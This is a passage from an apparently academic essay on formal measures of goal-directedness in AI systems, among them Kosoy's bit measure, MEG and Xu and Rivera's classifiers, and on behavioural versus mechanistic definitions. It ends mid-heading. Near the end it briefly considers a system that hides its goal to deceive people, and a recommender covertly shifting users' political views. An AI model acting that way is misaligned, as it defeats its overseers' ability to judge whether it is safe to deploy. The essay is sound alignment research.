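The only goals considered in this grid were the four balloons, which ruled out indicator functions. For the general case, Orseau and colleagues suggest giving each hypothesis a prior weight of 2⁻ᴸ, where L is its length in bits. An indicator function written out as a 1,024-bit table then gets a weight of 2⁻¹⁰²⁴, while a 100-bit goal gets 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

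### Kosoy's measure

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a measure that gives a score in bits instead of a probability. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she looks for a utility function that a policy does well on and that is much simpler than the policy. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, write out her definition, which amounts to this:

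score = (bits in the shortest policy that does at least as well on *u*) − (bits needed to specify *u* and the agent's beliefs).

The policy's final score is its highest score across all choices of utility function *u* and beliefs. The beliefs are a prior over possible worlds that favours simple ones.

In the lamp example, suppose the robot's policy is a random table. If *u* is its indicator function, no other policy does as well, so the first term is about 1,024 bits. But *u* also takes about 1,024 bits to specify, so the score is about zero. The light-seeking robot also scores close to zero, because its goal and the rule it follows each take only 100 bits to specify. Kosoy's measure therefore gives a high score only to policies that are hard to specify but have a goal that is easy to specify.

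Suppose the rules of go and the aim of winning take 5,000 bits to describe, and the shortest policy as strong as a certain player takes 1,000,000. The player then scores at least 995,000. A policy's score can't exceed the length of its own shortest description, because the shortest policy that does as well can't be longer than that. Kosoy suggests thinking of the score as the number of bits in that description that contribute to the policy's agency.

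The go example is slightly misleading, because a short program could play perfectly by trying every possible continuation, although it would take absurdly long. If we count only program length, the shortest strong policy needs little more than the 5,000 bits for the goal, and the score falls sharply. In Kosoy's current version, high scores are possible because the agent has to deal with so many possible worlds that no program can calculate the ideal policy. AIXI, the ideal agent for such a prior, has an infinite score. Kosoy expects to need eventually a measure of complexity that takes into account the computing resources a program uses.

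The score also depends on how capable a policy is. If a go player is weak, some much shorter policy will do at least as well, and the first term falls. A weak player therefore scores lower than a master, even if it wants to win just as much.

Nobody can calculate Kosoy's score exactly, because it requires a search over every utility function and finding the shortest program is uncomputable. Xu and Rivera use a more practical ratio: the probability of getting a policy by picking a random reward function and then a random optimal policy for it, divided by the probability of getting it by picking a policy at random. For example, suppose there are two rooms, A and B, each with a random reward, and an agent in either room can stay or move to the other. The optimal policy is to go to the room with the higher reward and stay there. Going to A and staying has a probability of 1/2 under the first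 method and 1/4 under the second, so it scores 2, and so does going to B and staying. Always switching rooms and always staying put both score 0, because neither is optimal unless the rewards happen to be equal. If the rewards were for moves instead of rooms, always switching would sometimes be optimal, so it would score above 0.

Xu and Rivera also tried rewarding only a few states or moves, to favour simple goals. They trained classifiers to estimate the ratios, with mixed results. In random worlds with ten states and four actions, rarely staying in the same state was the best sign that a policy was optimal for some reward. But in a simulated taxi game, scrambling 70 to 80 of a trained policy's actions so that it got stuck in loops hardly changed its rating. They also argue, loosely, that short-sighted policies should score low, because a reward that makes one next step very attractive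 fits many other policies equally well.

### The choice of language

All these bit counts depend on the programming language. In one language, "move towards the light" might take 100 bits and "twitch exactly as this robot does" a million, but someone could design another language in which a single 0 stands for the robot's indicator function.

The usual reply is that changing languages changes any description's length by only a limited amount, because we can always add a translator. Suppose the translator takes 2,000 bits. In the second language, "move towards the light" might take 2,100 bits, which is more than the 1,024-bit table. But if the robot receives 20 signals instead of ten, the table grows to 1,048,576 bits, while the goal still takes no more than 2,100. Similarly, changing the language changes Kosoy's score by only a limited amount.

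This reply works for systems whose behaviour is rich enough to make the translator's length insignificant. It doesn't help much with thermostats, or with the light-seeking robot when its rival is another 100-bit rule. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the translator can be arbitrarily long, and that what makes a language reasonable is an old open problem. Orseau and colleagues accept some dependence on the choice of language. They want the probability that a system is an agent to reflect the observer's background knowledge, and suggest that it could also reflect how much the observer can compute. Two observers may therefore disagree about a thermostat without either being wrong.

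### Simplicity and irrationality

A harder problem is that preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out degenerate planner-reward pairs even in a reasonable language, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed. One such pair combines the indicator reward with a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.

The light-seeking robot shows why. Suppose the sensible explanation, a planner that maximises reward and a reward for moving towards the light, takes 100 bits. Running that explanation produces the robot's policy, so the policy itself has a program of little more than 100 bits. An indicator function can call that program and award 1 if the robot's action matches the output, which might take 120 bits in total. The 1,024 bits we counted earlier were for an indicator function written as a table, which is a needlessly long way to write a simple policy. The sensible explanation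 is 924 bits shorter than the table but only about 20 bits shorter than the indicator that calls the program.

The same trick works for any policy, so no explanation can be much simpler than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann add that reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward adds almost no complexity. The explanation "wants light and is good at getting it" is therefore about as simple as "wants darkness and is as bad as possible at getting it".

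They argue that the sensible explanation of human behaviour is probably longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to include people's biases as well as what they want. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation has to include the strength of each such bias. It also requires deciding what counts as a bias, on which people disagree with each other and sometimes with themselves. An indicator function needs none of this, because it only copies what people do.

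Armstrong and Mindermann show that penalising computing time as well as length doesn't rule out the degenerate pairs either, at least if a planner can inspect the program that calculates the reward. The sensible pair also takes time to run, and the degenerate pairs can reproduce the policy in almost as little time.

Orseau and Kosoy can avoid this result because they don't count the planning needed to achieve a goal as part of the goal's complexity. A go player's goal then takes 5,000 bits to describe, however much computation it takes to work out the moves, while a direct description of the player has to include everything needed to produce good moves quickly. Armstrong and Mindermann compare complete explanations, including the planning, so describing the player by its goal no longer has this advantage.

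Whether to count the computation needed for planning as part of an explanation's complexity depends on what we want to predict. A passenger who knows that a taxi is heading for the airport can predict where it will end up without working out the route. To predict every turn, she has to plan the route herself, so that computation counts. Orseau and colleagues also warn that if we count computing time for devices but not planning for agents, everything may start to look like an agent. They suggest compensating by counting the length of each goal twice. A 100-bit goal would then count as 200 bits, so a 100-bit rule would be preferred to it. The go player's goal would count as 10,000 bits and still be preferred to a 1,000,000-bit policy.

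The problem of reversed signs matters less if we ask only whether a system has a goal, not which goal it has. If a system chooses between two actions, one of which is always better for a certain goal, then under Orseau and colleagues' formula, always taking the worse action fits that goal exactly as well as always taking the better one, because the formula allows for a planner that errs 100% of the time. A robot that always turns away from the lamp may be avoiding light or seeking it very badly, but it counts as an agent either way.

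Choosing between those two accounts requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. They think people must share some of these, since people often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes. Kosoy hopes that a high enough score will narrow down the possible goals. She doubts that there is a standard way to assign a utility function to a rock, but conjectured that AIXI's behaviour would almost determine its utility function. She later noted that the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions may be true. Another option is to name the candidate goal in advance, as *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) does. It measures how well we can predict a system's choices by assuming that the system is optimising a given utility function.

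Armstrong and Mindermann also consider looking inside the agent, as definitions of goal-directedness by internal structure do. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that he can beat only if he holds a pair of tens. She calls. She may want his money and think he is unlikely to hold the tens. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have decided from his confident play that he does hold them. The call is rational under either reward function, though the two are exact opposites. We might find out which one she has by reading the algorithm she uses, provided we know what its variables stand for, or by seeing what she does when she knows Bob's cards.

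*Goal-directedness*, an essay on agents with limited knowledge and reasoning, describes how the explanation that best predicts an incompetent agent's behaviour can get even a simple goal wrong. If a wasp flies into a trap baited with sugar water and can't get out, "it wants to be in the trap" predicts its behaviour better than "it wants sugar". If a chess player usually loses to a stronger opponent, "it is trying to lose" may predict the results better than "it is trying to win". The essay proposes adding the agent's limits to the explanation, such as how many moves ahead the player can search or what the wasp fails to understand about traps. These additions must improve the predictions enough to justify making the explanation longer.

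Observing an agent in other situations helps to justify attributing a particular goal to it. Suppose a wasp flies into a trap baited with sugar. If we put the sugar on a plate and leave the trap empty, a wasp that wants sugar will go to the plate. Similarly, if we give a losing chess player a weaker opponent, it will start to win, which is hard to explain if it is trying to lose.

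## Measuring goal-directedness against a chosen set of variables

Another way to rule out indicator functions is to decide in advance which variables the agent's goal may depend on. Suppose we ask whether a robot is trying to affect the temperature of a room. An indicator function that rewards each of the robot's twitches can't count as such a goal, however short its description, because it depends on the twitches and not on the temperature.

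*Measuring Goal-Directedness*, by Matt MacDermott and three colleagues, defines a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which builds on Dennett's intentional stance. An agent scores highly for a utility function if we can predict its actions much better by assuming that it optimises that function than by guessing at random.

### The mouse and the cheese

In MacDermott and colleagues' main example, a mouse stands in the middle of a grid with cheese to its left or right, each with probability 1/2. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on, and it moves left or right. They draw this as a causal Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence which. The cheese's position influences the mouse's movement, and the two together determine whether the mouse gets the cheese. We choose the movement as the decision variable and getting the cheese as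 the target variable, and set the utility to 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

Next we predict what a mouse with this goal would do. A mouse may want the cheese and still be bad at finding it, so the method builds a model for each average utility a mouse could achieve. Each model is the most random policy with that average, so that we assume nothing about the mouse except how well it does. For example, a mouse with an average utility of 0.6 finds the cheese 80% of the time, since 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The most random policy with this average goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, whichever side it is on. A mouse that always found the cheese on the right and found it 60% of the time on the left would have the same average, but if we used that policy as the model, we would be assuming a difference between the sides for no reason.

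All these models use the formula that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch used for agents that spread their choices. The probability of each action is proportional to the exponential of β times its expected utility, where β measures how reliably the agent pursues the goal. At β = 0 the model acts at random, and as β grows it gets closer to always taking the best action. If β is ln 2, the two directions get weights of 2 and 1/2, so the model goes towards the cheese with probability 2/2.5 = 0.8.

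The score is the average logarithm of the probability that the best model gives to the mouse's actual moves, minus the same figure for random guessing. For a mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best model is the one that does the same, and it gets

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50.

Random guessing gets ln(1/2) ≈ −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best model gives each move a probability of 1, whose logarithm is 0. The score is then 0.69, or one bit, which is the maximum for a choice between two options.

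A mouse that always goes right is just as predictable, but it scores 0. It finds the cheese half the time, so a model in which the mouse favours the cheese is wrong as often as it is right, and the best model is one in which the mouse chooses at random.

We can't tell from a score of 0.19 why the mouse sometimes misses. The mouse may not be very hungry, or may have a poor sense of smell. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues raise this as a general problem for behavioural measures.

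When an agent makes several decisions, its score is the sum of the scores for each decision, so the maximum for ten choices between two options is about 6.9. The value of each action includes the value of what follows, assuming the agent will be equally unreliable later. To find the best β, an algorithm compares the model's average utility with the agent's and raises β if the agent's is higher. If we don't know the agent's utility function, the algorithm can also search for the one that best predicts its behaviour.

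### Three properties and a theorem

MacDermott and colleagues proved that adding a constant to the utilities, or multiplying them all by the same nonzero number, doesn't change the score. Some older methods lack this property because they fix β at 1. Such a method predicts that the mouse will go to the cheese with probability 0.88 if the utilities are 1 and −1, but 0.98 if they are 2 and −2, although the preferences are the same. In MEG, doubling the utilities just halves the best β.

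The multiplier can be negative, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. As with Orseau and colleagues' formula, consistently avoiding something is as unlikely to happen by accident as consistently seeking it. If we want to tell the two mice apart, MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving a negative score to agents that do worse than chance.

Second, the score lies between zero and the sum of the logarithms of the number of options at each decision. An agent that acts uniformly at random scores zero, and an agent scores the maximum if its policy is the only best or the only worst one. Suppose a mouse can take three paths, two of which lead to cheese, and it always takes the first. A model that assumes the mouse wants cheese gives each of the two paths to cheese a probability of 1/2, so the score is ln(1/2) − ln(1/3) ≈ 0.41, well below the maximum of ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

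The third property is that an agent scores zero for anything it can't affect. If the mouse can't change the weather, every policy leads to the same weather on average. Wanting sunshine then gives it no reason to move one way rather than another, so the only model of a mouse that wants sunshine is one that moves at random.

They also proved that if an agent's decisions affect a later variable only through an earlier one, the agent is at least as goal-directed towards the earlier variable as towards the later one. Suppose a student's choice of route to the station affects whether she sits an exam only through whether she catches her train. She has a 90% chance of sitting the exam if she catches the train and a 20% chance if she doesn't. Let sitting the exam be worth 1 and missing it 0. If we instead make catching the train worth 0.9 and missing it 0.2, every policy has the same expected utility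 as before, so the models and their predictions are the same too. We can translate any utility function for the exam in this way, so her score for the train can't be lower than her score for the exam.

MacDermott and colleagues infer that an agent which is goal-directed about next week must also be goal-directed about tomorrow, so we don't have to look far into the future for evidence. This holds only if "tomorrow" includes everything through which the agent affects next week. If the student can also email the examiner to ask for a later start, the train is no longer the only way she can affect the outcome, and the theorem doesn't apply to the train alone.

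### Tests beside a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. At each step, there is a 30% chance that wind also pushes the agent up one square. It gets 10 points on the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else.

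They scored each policy twice, once against the actual rewards and once against the best utility function over squares that a small neural network could find.

In the first experiment, the agent acted at random a fraction ε of the time and otherwise followed the best policy. Both scores fell towards zero as ε rose. Between ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, the score for the actual rewards fell from 2.4 to 0.20, and the score for the best function found fell from 26.1 to 2.9.

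The gap between the two scores is large for an agent that nearly always takes the best action. One likely reason is that MEG's models make fewer mistakes when mistakes lose more points, whereas this agent was as likely to make a mistake beside the cliff as anywhere else. Mistakes there lost it many points, and a model that earned as few points would have to act much more randomly everywhere. Orseau and colleagues' agents make mistakes at a constant rate, so their method might suit this agent better.

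In the second experiment, the researchers made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to as many as four, and scored an optimal policy for each version.

| Goal squares | Score for the actual rewards | Score for the best function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the actual rewards fell by about half, although it rose slightly between three squares and four. When more policies do well, doing well is weaker evidence that an agent was trying to. The other score stayed high because the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its route better than the actual rewards do. A narrower goal therefore scored higher for the last policy, even though the researchers had computed that policy for a goal of four squares.

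The best function should score at least as high as the actual rewards, but in the first row the network's functions averaged 34.3, against 37.8 for the actual rewards. The search can therefore miss the best function, so its result is only a lower bound.

### Choosing what to leave out

The scores depend heavily on which variables we choose as targets. Suppose four mice face the original choice between left and right, and each follows a fixed rule.

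| Mouse | Target: whether it gets the cheese | Target: which side it ends up on | Target: where the cheese was and which side it ends up on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Avoids the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Always goes right | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

In the last column, a utility function can reward a particular movement for each position of the cheese. Such a utility function is an indicator function, so every mouse gets the maximum goal-directedness score.

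MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions if the class of utility functions is expressive enough. For the mice, this requires letting the utility depend on what the mouse saw as well as what it did, because the side it chose isn't enough for the first two mice. If a mouse moves at random, the last column measures only how predictable it is. A mouse that goes left 70% of the time, regardless of where the cheese is, scores 0.08.

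Adding a variable to the list of targets cannot lower the score, because all the earlier utility functions are still available. With a long enough list, every deterministic agent gets the maximum score. The measure avoids Shah's result only because someone chooses which variables to leave off the list. MacDermott and colleagues also acknowledge this, and mention a penalty for complicated utility functions as the alternative. They add that it wouldn't be very informative to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes.

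Leaving out the actions doesn't help if another variable on the list records them. Suppose the truth-telling agent in the world with eight states always chooses between a truthful state and the lying state four below it, such as 6 and 2, and meets the four possible choices equally often. It scores 0.69 towards the exact state of the world one tick later, though it cares only about telling the truth now. It scores 0 towards any two of that state's three binary digits, because two digits give no information about whether it told the truth. The measure therefore counts the agent's technical preference about the distant future when the targets describe the world completely, but not when they are coarse.

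A list of variables can also be too short. If a recommendation system is trying to change its users' political views and we measure only their clicks, the score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as evidence of goal-directedness from the chosen variables, and warn that a lack of such evidence doesn't show that the agent has no goal.

The evidence also comes only from situations the agent actually reaches. Suppose two mice would behave identically in every room, but one begins by walking into a room with cheese and the other into an empty one. The first mouse can score high while the second scores zero. And we cannot calculate MEG just by watching the agent, because we need to know how other policies would have turned out.

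### Sampling rewards at random

As in the example with two rooms, Xu and Rivera use a ratio that compares the chance of getting a policy from random rewards with the chance of picking it at random. It doesn't measure how well one particular goal predicts an agent. They call the rewards sparse when only a few states or moves have one. They also allow for imperfect agents by including nearly optimal policies.

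Someone still has to choose what the rewards can depend on. Suppose the agent plays L or R twice, and each of the four histories has its own random reward. A policy specifies a first move, a reply to L and a reply to R, so there are eight policies, and by symmetry each has a 1/8 chance of being the best. Picking a policy at random also gives each a 1/8 chance, so all eight get the neutral score of 1 on Xu and Rivera's measure. When the goal can depend on the whole history, as it can here, MEG gives every deterministic policy the highest possible score. We learn nothing about the agent from either measure, because it would get the same score whichever of these policies it followed.

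Calculating these probabilities directly is impractical, so Xu and Rivera estimate them with a classifier. They generate half the policies from random rewards and the other half at random, then train the classifier to tell the two kinds apart. If it gives a policy a probability *p* of having come from a reward, the policy's score is *p*/(1 − *p*). The agent that goes to room A and stays there has a score of 2, which corresponds to a probability of 2/3.

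Their first test used 10,000 small worlds in which the agent could always stay where it was. The best clue was how rarely a policy stayed put, followed by how many states the agent could reach directly from those it visited. Earlier theoretical work had linked both features to power-seeking, because an agent that keeps moving and visits well-connected states has more options available. However, the classifiers couldn't distinguish policies for sparse rewards from policies for ordinary random rewards.

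Xu and Rivera found little to detect in worlds with less structure. When they drew 10,000 random reward functions for a world with random transitions, the most common optimal policy appeared only one to three times. Optimal policies were spread almost as evenly as random ones, much as in the L/R example.

The taxi game gave conflicting results. An earlier write-up, *Measuring coherence and goal directedness in RL policies*, reported that the classifiers' ratings matched intuition on its test cases. These included scrambled policies, which the classifiers in the later paper did not rate lower. In the later paper, Xu and Rivera also altered trained policies by replacing about half of the actions that left the taxi where it was. They expected good policies to stay in states with high rewards, but the classifiers rated the altered policies higher than the originals. Xu and Rivera call these tests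 inconclusive and note that a classifier is hard to check without a definitive set of goal-directed policies to compare it with.

They also tried the idea on Meta's language model LLaMA-2-7B. They trained one version on every token (a word or part of a word) in the solutions to a set of maths problems, and another on a single random token from each solution, as a counterpart to sparse rewards. A classifier learned to tell the two versions apart from their activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. The classifier also worked on models trained on a different set of maths problems, and it placed a model trained on ten tokens per solution between the single-token and every-token versions.

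So the amount of feedback a model gets in training detectably affects its activations. The link to goals is much weaker, because both versions were learning to reproduce the same solutions, one with less feedback than the other. Xu and Rivera warn that the classifier may be detecting quirks of their training process.

### The absent cheese and the black hole

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) criticises both measures and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of its examples change the mouse's surroundings.

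In one example, the grid contains no cheese. Every way of moving is then equally good, so we can't distinguish a mouse that wanders at random from one that is doing its best to find cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the definition makes every agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. This is a fair objection to the verbal definition, because random wandering fits the prediction perfectly. But the formal score subtracts what random guessing would achieve, so the mouse scores 0.

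They reply that 0 is also the highest score any mouse could get in that grid, so all behaviour there is equally goal-directed towards cheese. If we treat the score as evidence, though, this means only that we can't tell whether a mouse wants cheese until we put some in the grid.

In another example, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that the property about things an agent can't affect covers this case, since the diagram may still have an arrow from the mouse's movement to the outcome. The definition does cover it, because if both directions have the same utility, every policy has the same average utility and the score is 0 with or without the arrow. But they are right that the answer depends on how we describe the outcome. If we count falling in from the left and from the right as different outcomes, a mouse that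 always falls in from the left scores 0.69.

### Cheese in general or cheddar in particular

Rajcic and Søgaard also ask what the mouse is supposed to want. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any piece, and may want to eat it now, save it for later or keep it from another mouse. They argue that we can't generally distinguish a goal from a slightly more specific version of it without precisely defining both, and that such definitions are impractical outside toy examples.

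We can answer some of these questions with MEG. Suppose one path leads to cheddar, one to brie and one to nothing, and we score two mice for two possible goals.

| Mouse | Goal: any cheese | Goal: cheddar |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the cheddar | 0.41 | 1.10 |
| Takes cheddar and brie equally often | 0.41 | 0.06 |

The scores show that the first mouse's behaviour fits a goal of cheddar better and the second's fits a goal of any cheese better. The scores can distinguish these goals because the two cheeses are on different paths. If cheddar were the only cheese on offer, both goals would lead to the same predictions and get the same score. An experimenter can distinguish between other goals, for instance by offering cheddar tomorrow or brie today, but each experiment compares only the goals that someone has thought of.

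Even with both cheeses on offer, the wrong goal may score higher. The first mouse may like all cheese and take the cheddar because it is nearest. The narrower goal would still score higher, as it did in CliffWorld. Moving the cheddar further away would test this explanation but would not rule out others. Whoever defines the target variable also has to decide whether a mouse that acquired the legal rights to some cheese would have obtained it, because no experiment can settle that.

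### Two mice, and a search for goals in the weights

In another of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples, two mice watch each other as they decide where to go. Each mouse's movement influences the other's, so the diagram contains a loop, which causal Bayesian networks don't allow. We can remove the loop by dividing time into short steps, so that each mouse reacts to what the other did in the previous step. We can then use MEG to score one mouse, treating the other's policy as part of the first mouse's surroundings.

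That score holds only while the other mouse's policy stays the same. Suppose the mice are competing and one moves away from the cheese. The second mouse has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the answer depends on what the first expects the second to think. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that calculations that account for such reasoning quickly become intractable. MEG doesn't solve this problem.

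Rajcic and Søgaard also argue against looking for goals inside a system, which is what Xu and Rivera did with the language model. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. They explain this by saying that networks can implement the same goal in many different ways, though they accept that their choice of classifier may also have contributed. The experiment doesn't contradict Xu and Rivera's result, which came from activations and concerned how much feedback a model had received.

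### Whether the score is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that these measures reveal how well a formal model fits a system, not an underlying property of the system. They would prefer to study how goal-directed behaviour arises in realistic simulations with many agents. They accept that the measures can be useful if researchers make their assumptions clear and apply the measures in suitable settings.

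Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, reach a similar conclusion about agency as a whole. They argue that an observer must decide where the agent ends and its surroundings begin, which causal variables to use, which goals are meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. For example, we could describe a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° as having the goal of keeping it at 20°, but we can't tell from the thermostat alone whether that goal is meaningful. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this view makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system.

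MEG is objective in the same way as speed. A passenger walking forward through a train may be moving at 5 km/h relative to the carriage and 105 km/h relative to the ground. Both speeds are correct, and anyone who uses the same frame of reference will measure the same speed. Similarly, researchers who agree on the agent's policy, its surroundings and the target variables will calculate the same MEG score.

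We can convert a speed relative to a train into a speed relative to the ground if we know how fast the train is going, but a mouse's score for getting the cheese doesn't determine its score for ending up on the left. Researchers have to choose the variables for reasons outside the measure, such as what they worry an agent might do. If they suspect that a recommendation system is changing people's political views, they need to include those views among the variables.

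## Whether behaviour is enough or the inner workings matter

MEG gives two systems the same score if they have the same policy and surroundings. It therefore can't distinguish the two chess machines from earlier, one of which ranks positions while the other looks up the same moves in a table. That seems wrong to many people, because only the first does anything resembling trying to win. The philosopher Ned Block raised a similar objection about intelligence.

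### A machine with every answer written down

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagined a machine that can hold a sensible typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's remarks are all sensible. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge replies, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. Nobody could really write the list, because even a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10³⁰ possible ten-word opening remarks.

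Block's machine would reply sensibly whatever the judge typed, but he thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers had done all the thinking in advance. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. One objection was that he was just giving "intelligent" a new meaning. Block replied with the example of a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's chess is brilliant, but once we know his method, we no longer take it as evidence that he is clever.

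Block would count Martians with a very different psychology as intelligent, so he didn't require intelligent beings to think as humans do. He thought his machine wasn't intelligent because its processing lacked a certain richness, which he admitted he couldn't define.

Shah applied a similar comparison to goals in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), using two players of noughts and crosses. One reads the rules and searches the possible continuations for the best move. The other looks up its move in a table. The table needs at most 3⁹ = 19,683 rows, because each of the nine squares is empty or holds a nought or a cross. The two play identically until someone reverses the rules so that three in a row loses. The searcher then plays the new game perfectly, while the table player keeps completing lines and losing.

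This is a good reason to call only the searcher goal-directed, but the two players don't have the same policy. The searcher takes the rules as an input, so its policy includes what it would do under the reversed rules, and the two policies differ under those rules. A bigger table would make them match. If each of the eight possible lines can win, lose or do nothing, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 sets of rules, and a table that covers them all needs up to 3¹⁷ = 129,140,163 rows. With that table, the two players make the same move in every position under every set of rules, and we can ask whether they still differ in goal-directedness.

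### Why behaviour might be enough

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, argued that the inner workings don't matter. People ask whether an AI system is goal-directed because they want to know how safe and how capable it is, and both depend on what it does. If two systems would do the same thing in every situation, they are equally dangerous. Similarly, if you want to know whether a man will punch you, it doesn't matter whether he is angry or only pretending, as long as he would act the same way in every situation.

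Shimi's critics replied that a property can help predict behaviour without being defined by it. A doctor who knows that a patient has an infection can predict a fever, but an infection isn't just whatever produces a fever. Goal-directedness could likewise be one cause of dangerous behaviour among several. Shimi accepted that his argument probably failed, though he still wanted to treat systems with identical behaviour as equally goal-directed.

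A policy also doesn't describe what happens when someone alters the machine. Suppose the searcher counts a win as +1 and a loss as −1. Swapping the two signs would make it try to lose under every set of rules, whereas making the table player do the same could mean rewriting millions of rows. The searcher is therefore much easier to turn against its owner, even though the two machines had the same policy before the change. A defender of the behavioural view could count such alterations as inputs, but then the machines would have different policies, and the difference would depend on their inner workings.

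### What a sample of behaviour leaves out

In practice, nobody sees a complete policy. Watching the searcher play 1,000 games reveals at most 9,000 moves, which leaves more than 129 million rows of the equivalent table unobserved. But someone who reads the searcher's code can predict its moves even under rules that nobody has tried.

Ngo made this point in reply to Shimi by comparing the full AlphaGo program, which searches through possible games, with its network alone. The difference in how they choose moves would be hard to detect from their play, but knowing about it helps to predict how they will play in unfamiliar positions. Ngo also doubted that anyone could build two generally intelligent systems that behaved identically everywhere but worked very differently inside, except with something like an infinite table. He thought such a remote possibility shouldn't determine how we use an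 everyday concept.

In *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, Shimi concedes that we probably need to know a system's structure to find out what it will do. He still holds that behaviour is what we want to predict, and that even a structural definition has to pick out structures that lead to a certain range of behaviour. When a commenter asked about a system that temporarily hides its goal to deceive people, Shimi answered that it would eventually have to act on the goal to achieve it. That is probably true, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide beforehand whether to use the system.

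Looking inside a system can also mislead an observer. Shah imagines an agent that predicts the world very well but doesn't use its predictions when it acts. Suppose a machine can calculate the chance of winning from any chess position, but always plays the legal move that comes first alphabetically. An engineer who found the forecasts inside it might expect it to play like a grandmaster, but it plays exactly like a machine that contains only the alphabetical rule. To show that a system is pursuing a goal, we need evidence that its internal representations affect its actions.

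### A goal and something that pursues it

In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* (2021), Mark Xu (not Rivera's co-author) proposed a definition based on a system's inner workings. A system is mechanistically goal-directed if we can separate it into a goal and a process that pursues that goal. The noughts and crosses searcher qualifies because the rules define winning and the search finds moves that lead to a win. The table player has no such parts, even if its table covers every set of rules.

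Xu compares this to the difference between two kinds of finite automaton, a simple machine that reads a string of symbols and accepts or rejects it. A deterministic automaton follows one path through its internal states, while a nondeterministic one can follow several at once and accepts the string if any of them succeeds. To check whether the tenth symbol from the end is a 1, a nondeterministic automaton needs 11 states and a deterministic one needs 1,024. Both accept the same strings, so we have to examine an automaton's internal workings to know which kind it is.

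He conjectures that systems that behave as if they had goals will usually contain these parts, at least when the goals are complicated enough and the environments varied enough. But a large collection of rules of thumb might work just as well, and he leaves open how much such rules could achieve. His example is a maze-solving program, which could use either good rules of thumb or a systematic search.

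A commenter objected that the two programs wouldn't behave the same in every maze. For instance, a program that follows the wall on its right gets through any maze whose walls are all connected. But if the goal is in the middle and a separate loop of wall surrounds it, that program can circle forever, while one that searches systematically reaches the goal. An observer who tests only mazes with connected walls won't see this difference.

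On Xu's definition, a short-sighted agent can be fully goal-directed. He notes that a short-sighted planner and a far-sighted one may differ internally only in their discount factor. But he thinks far-sighted agents are more dangerous.

Byrnes has a similar view of preferences. For agents that constantly search through possible plans, he uses "preference" to mean whatever the search maximises. In MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, programmers wrote the search into the source code, and the program learned how the game works and how valuable different positions are. This kind of preference is part of the algorithm, so an observer doesn't have to infer it from the program's moves. The twitching robot runs no search, so it has no such preference, however many utility functions fit its behaviour.

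However, we could build a robot that stores the indicator function, compares the available actions at each step, and takes the one to which the function assigns 1. It would twitch exactly as before, but it would now contain a preference in Byrnes's sense and a very short search. Xu's definition can exclude this robot because it also requires the goal to be relatively compact, and this robot's goal contains the entire policy. So a mechanistic definition, like a behavioural one, has to limit what counts as a goal.

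Shah doubts that an internal search is either necessary or sufficient for goal-directedness. A program that searches for actions whose names begin with "A" has no goal in the ordinary sense, while many people pursue goals even though their brains contain no fixed goal that they consult when they act. An internal search or goal is also hard to find in a neural network. Xu and Rivera's classifier detected how much feedback a model had received rather than its goals, and Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a system can ever settle whether it is goal-directed.

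Psychologists distinguish goals from habits without needing to find such parts. According to *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, preceding stimuli control a habit, whereas consequences control goal-directed behaviour. A commuter who sets off for the office on a Saturday is acting out of habit. If she takes another road because a bridge has closed, she is responding to the consequences of her choice.

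### Changing what actions do

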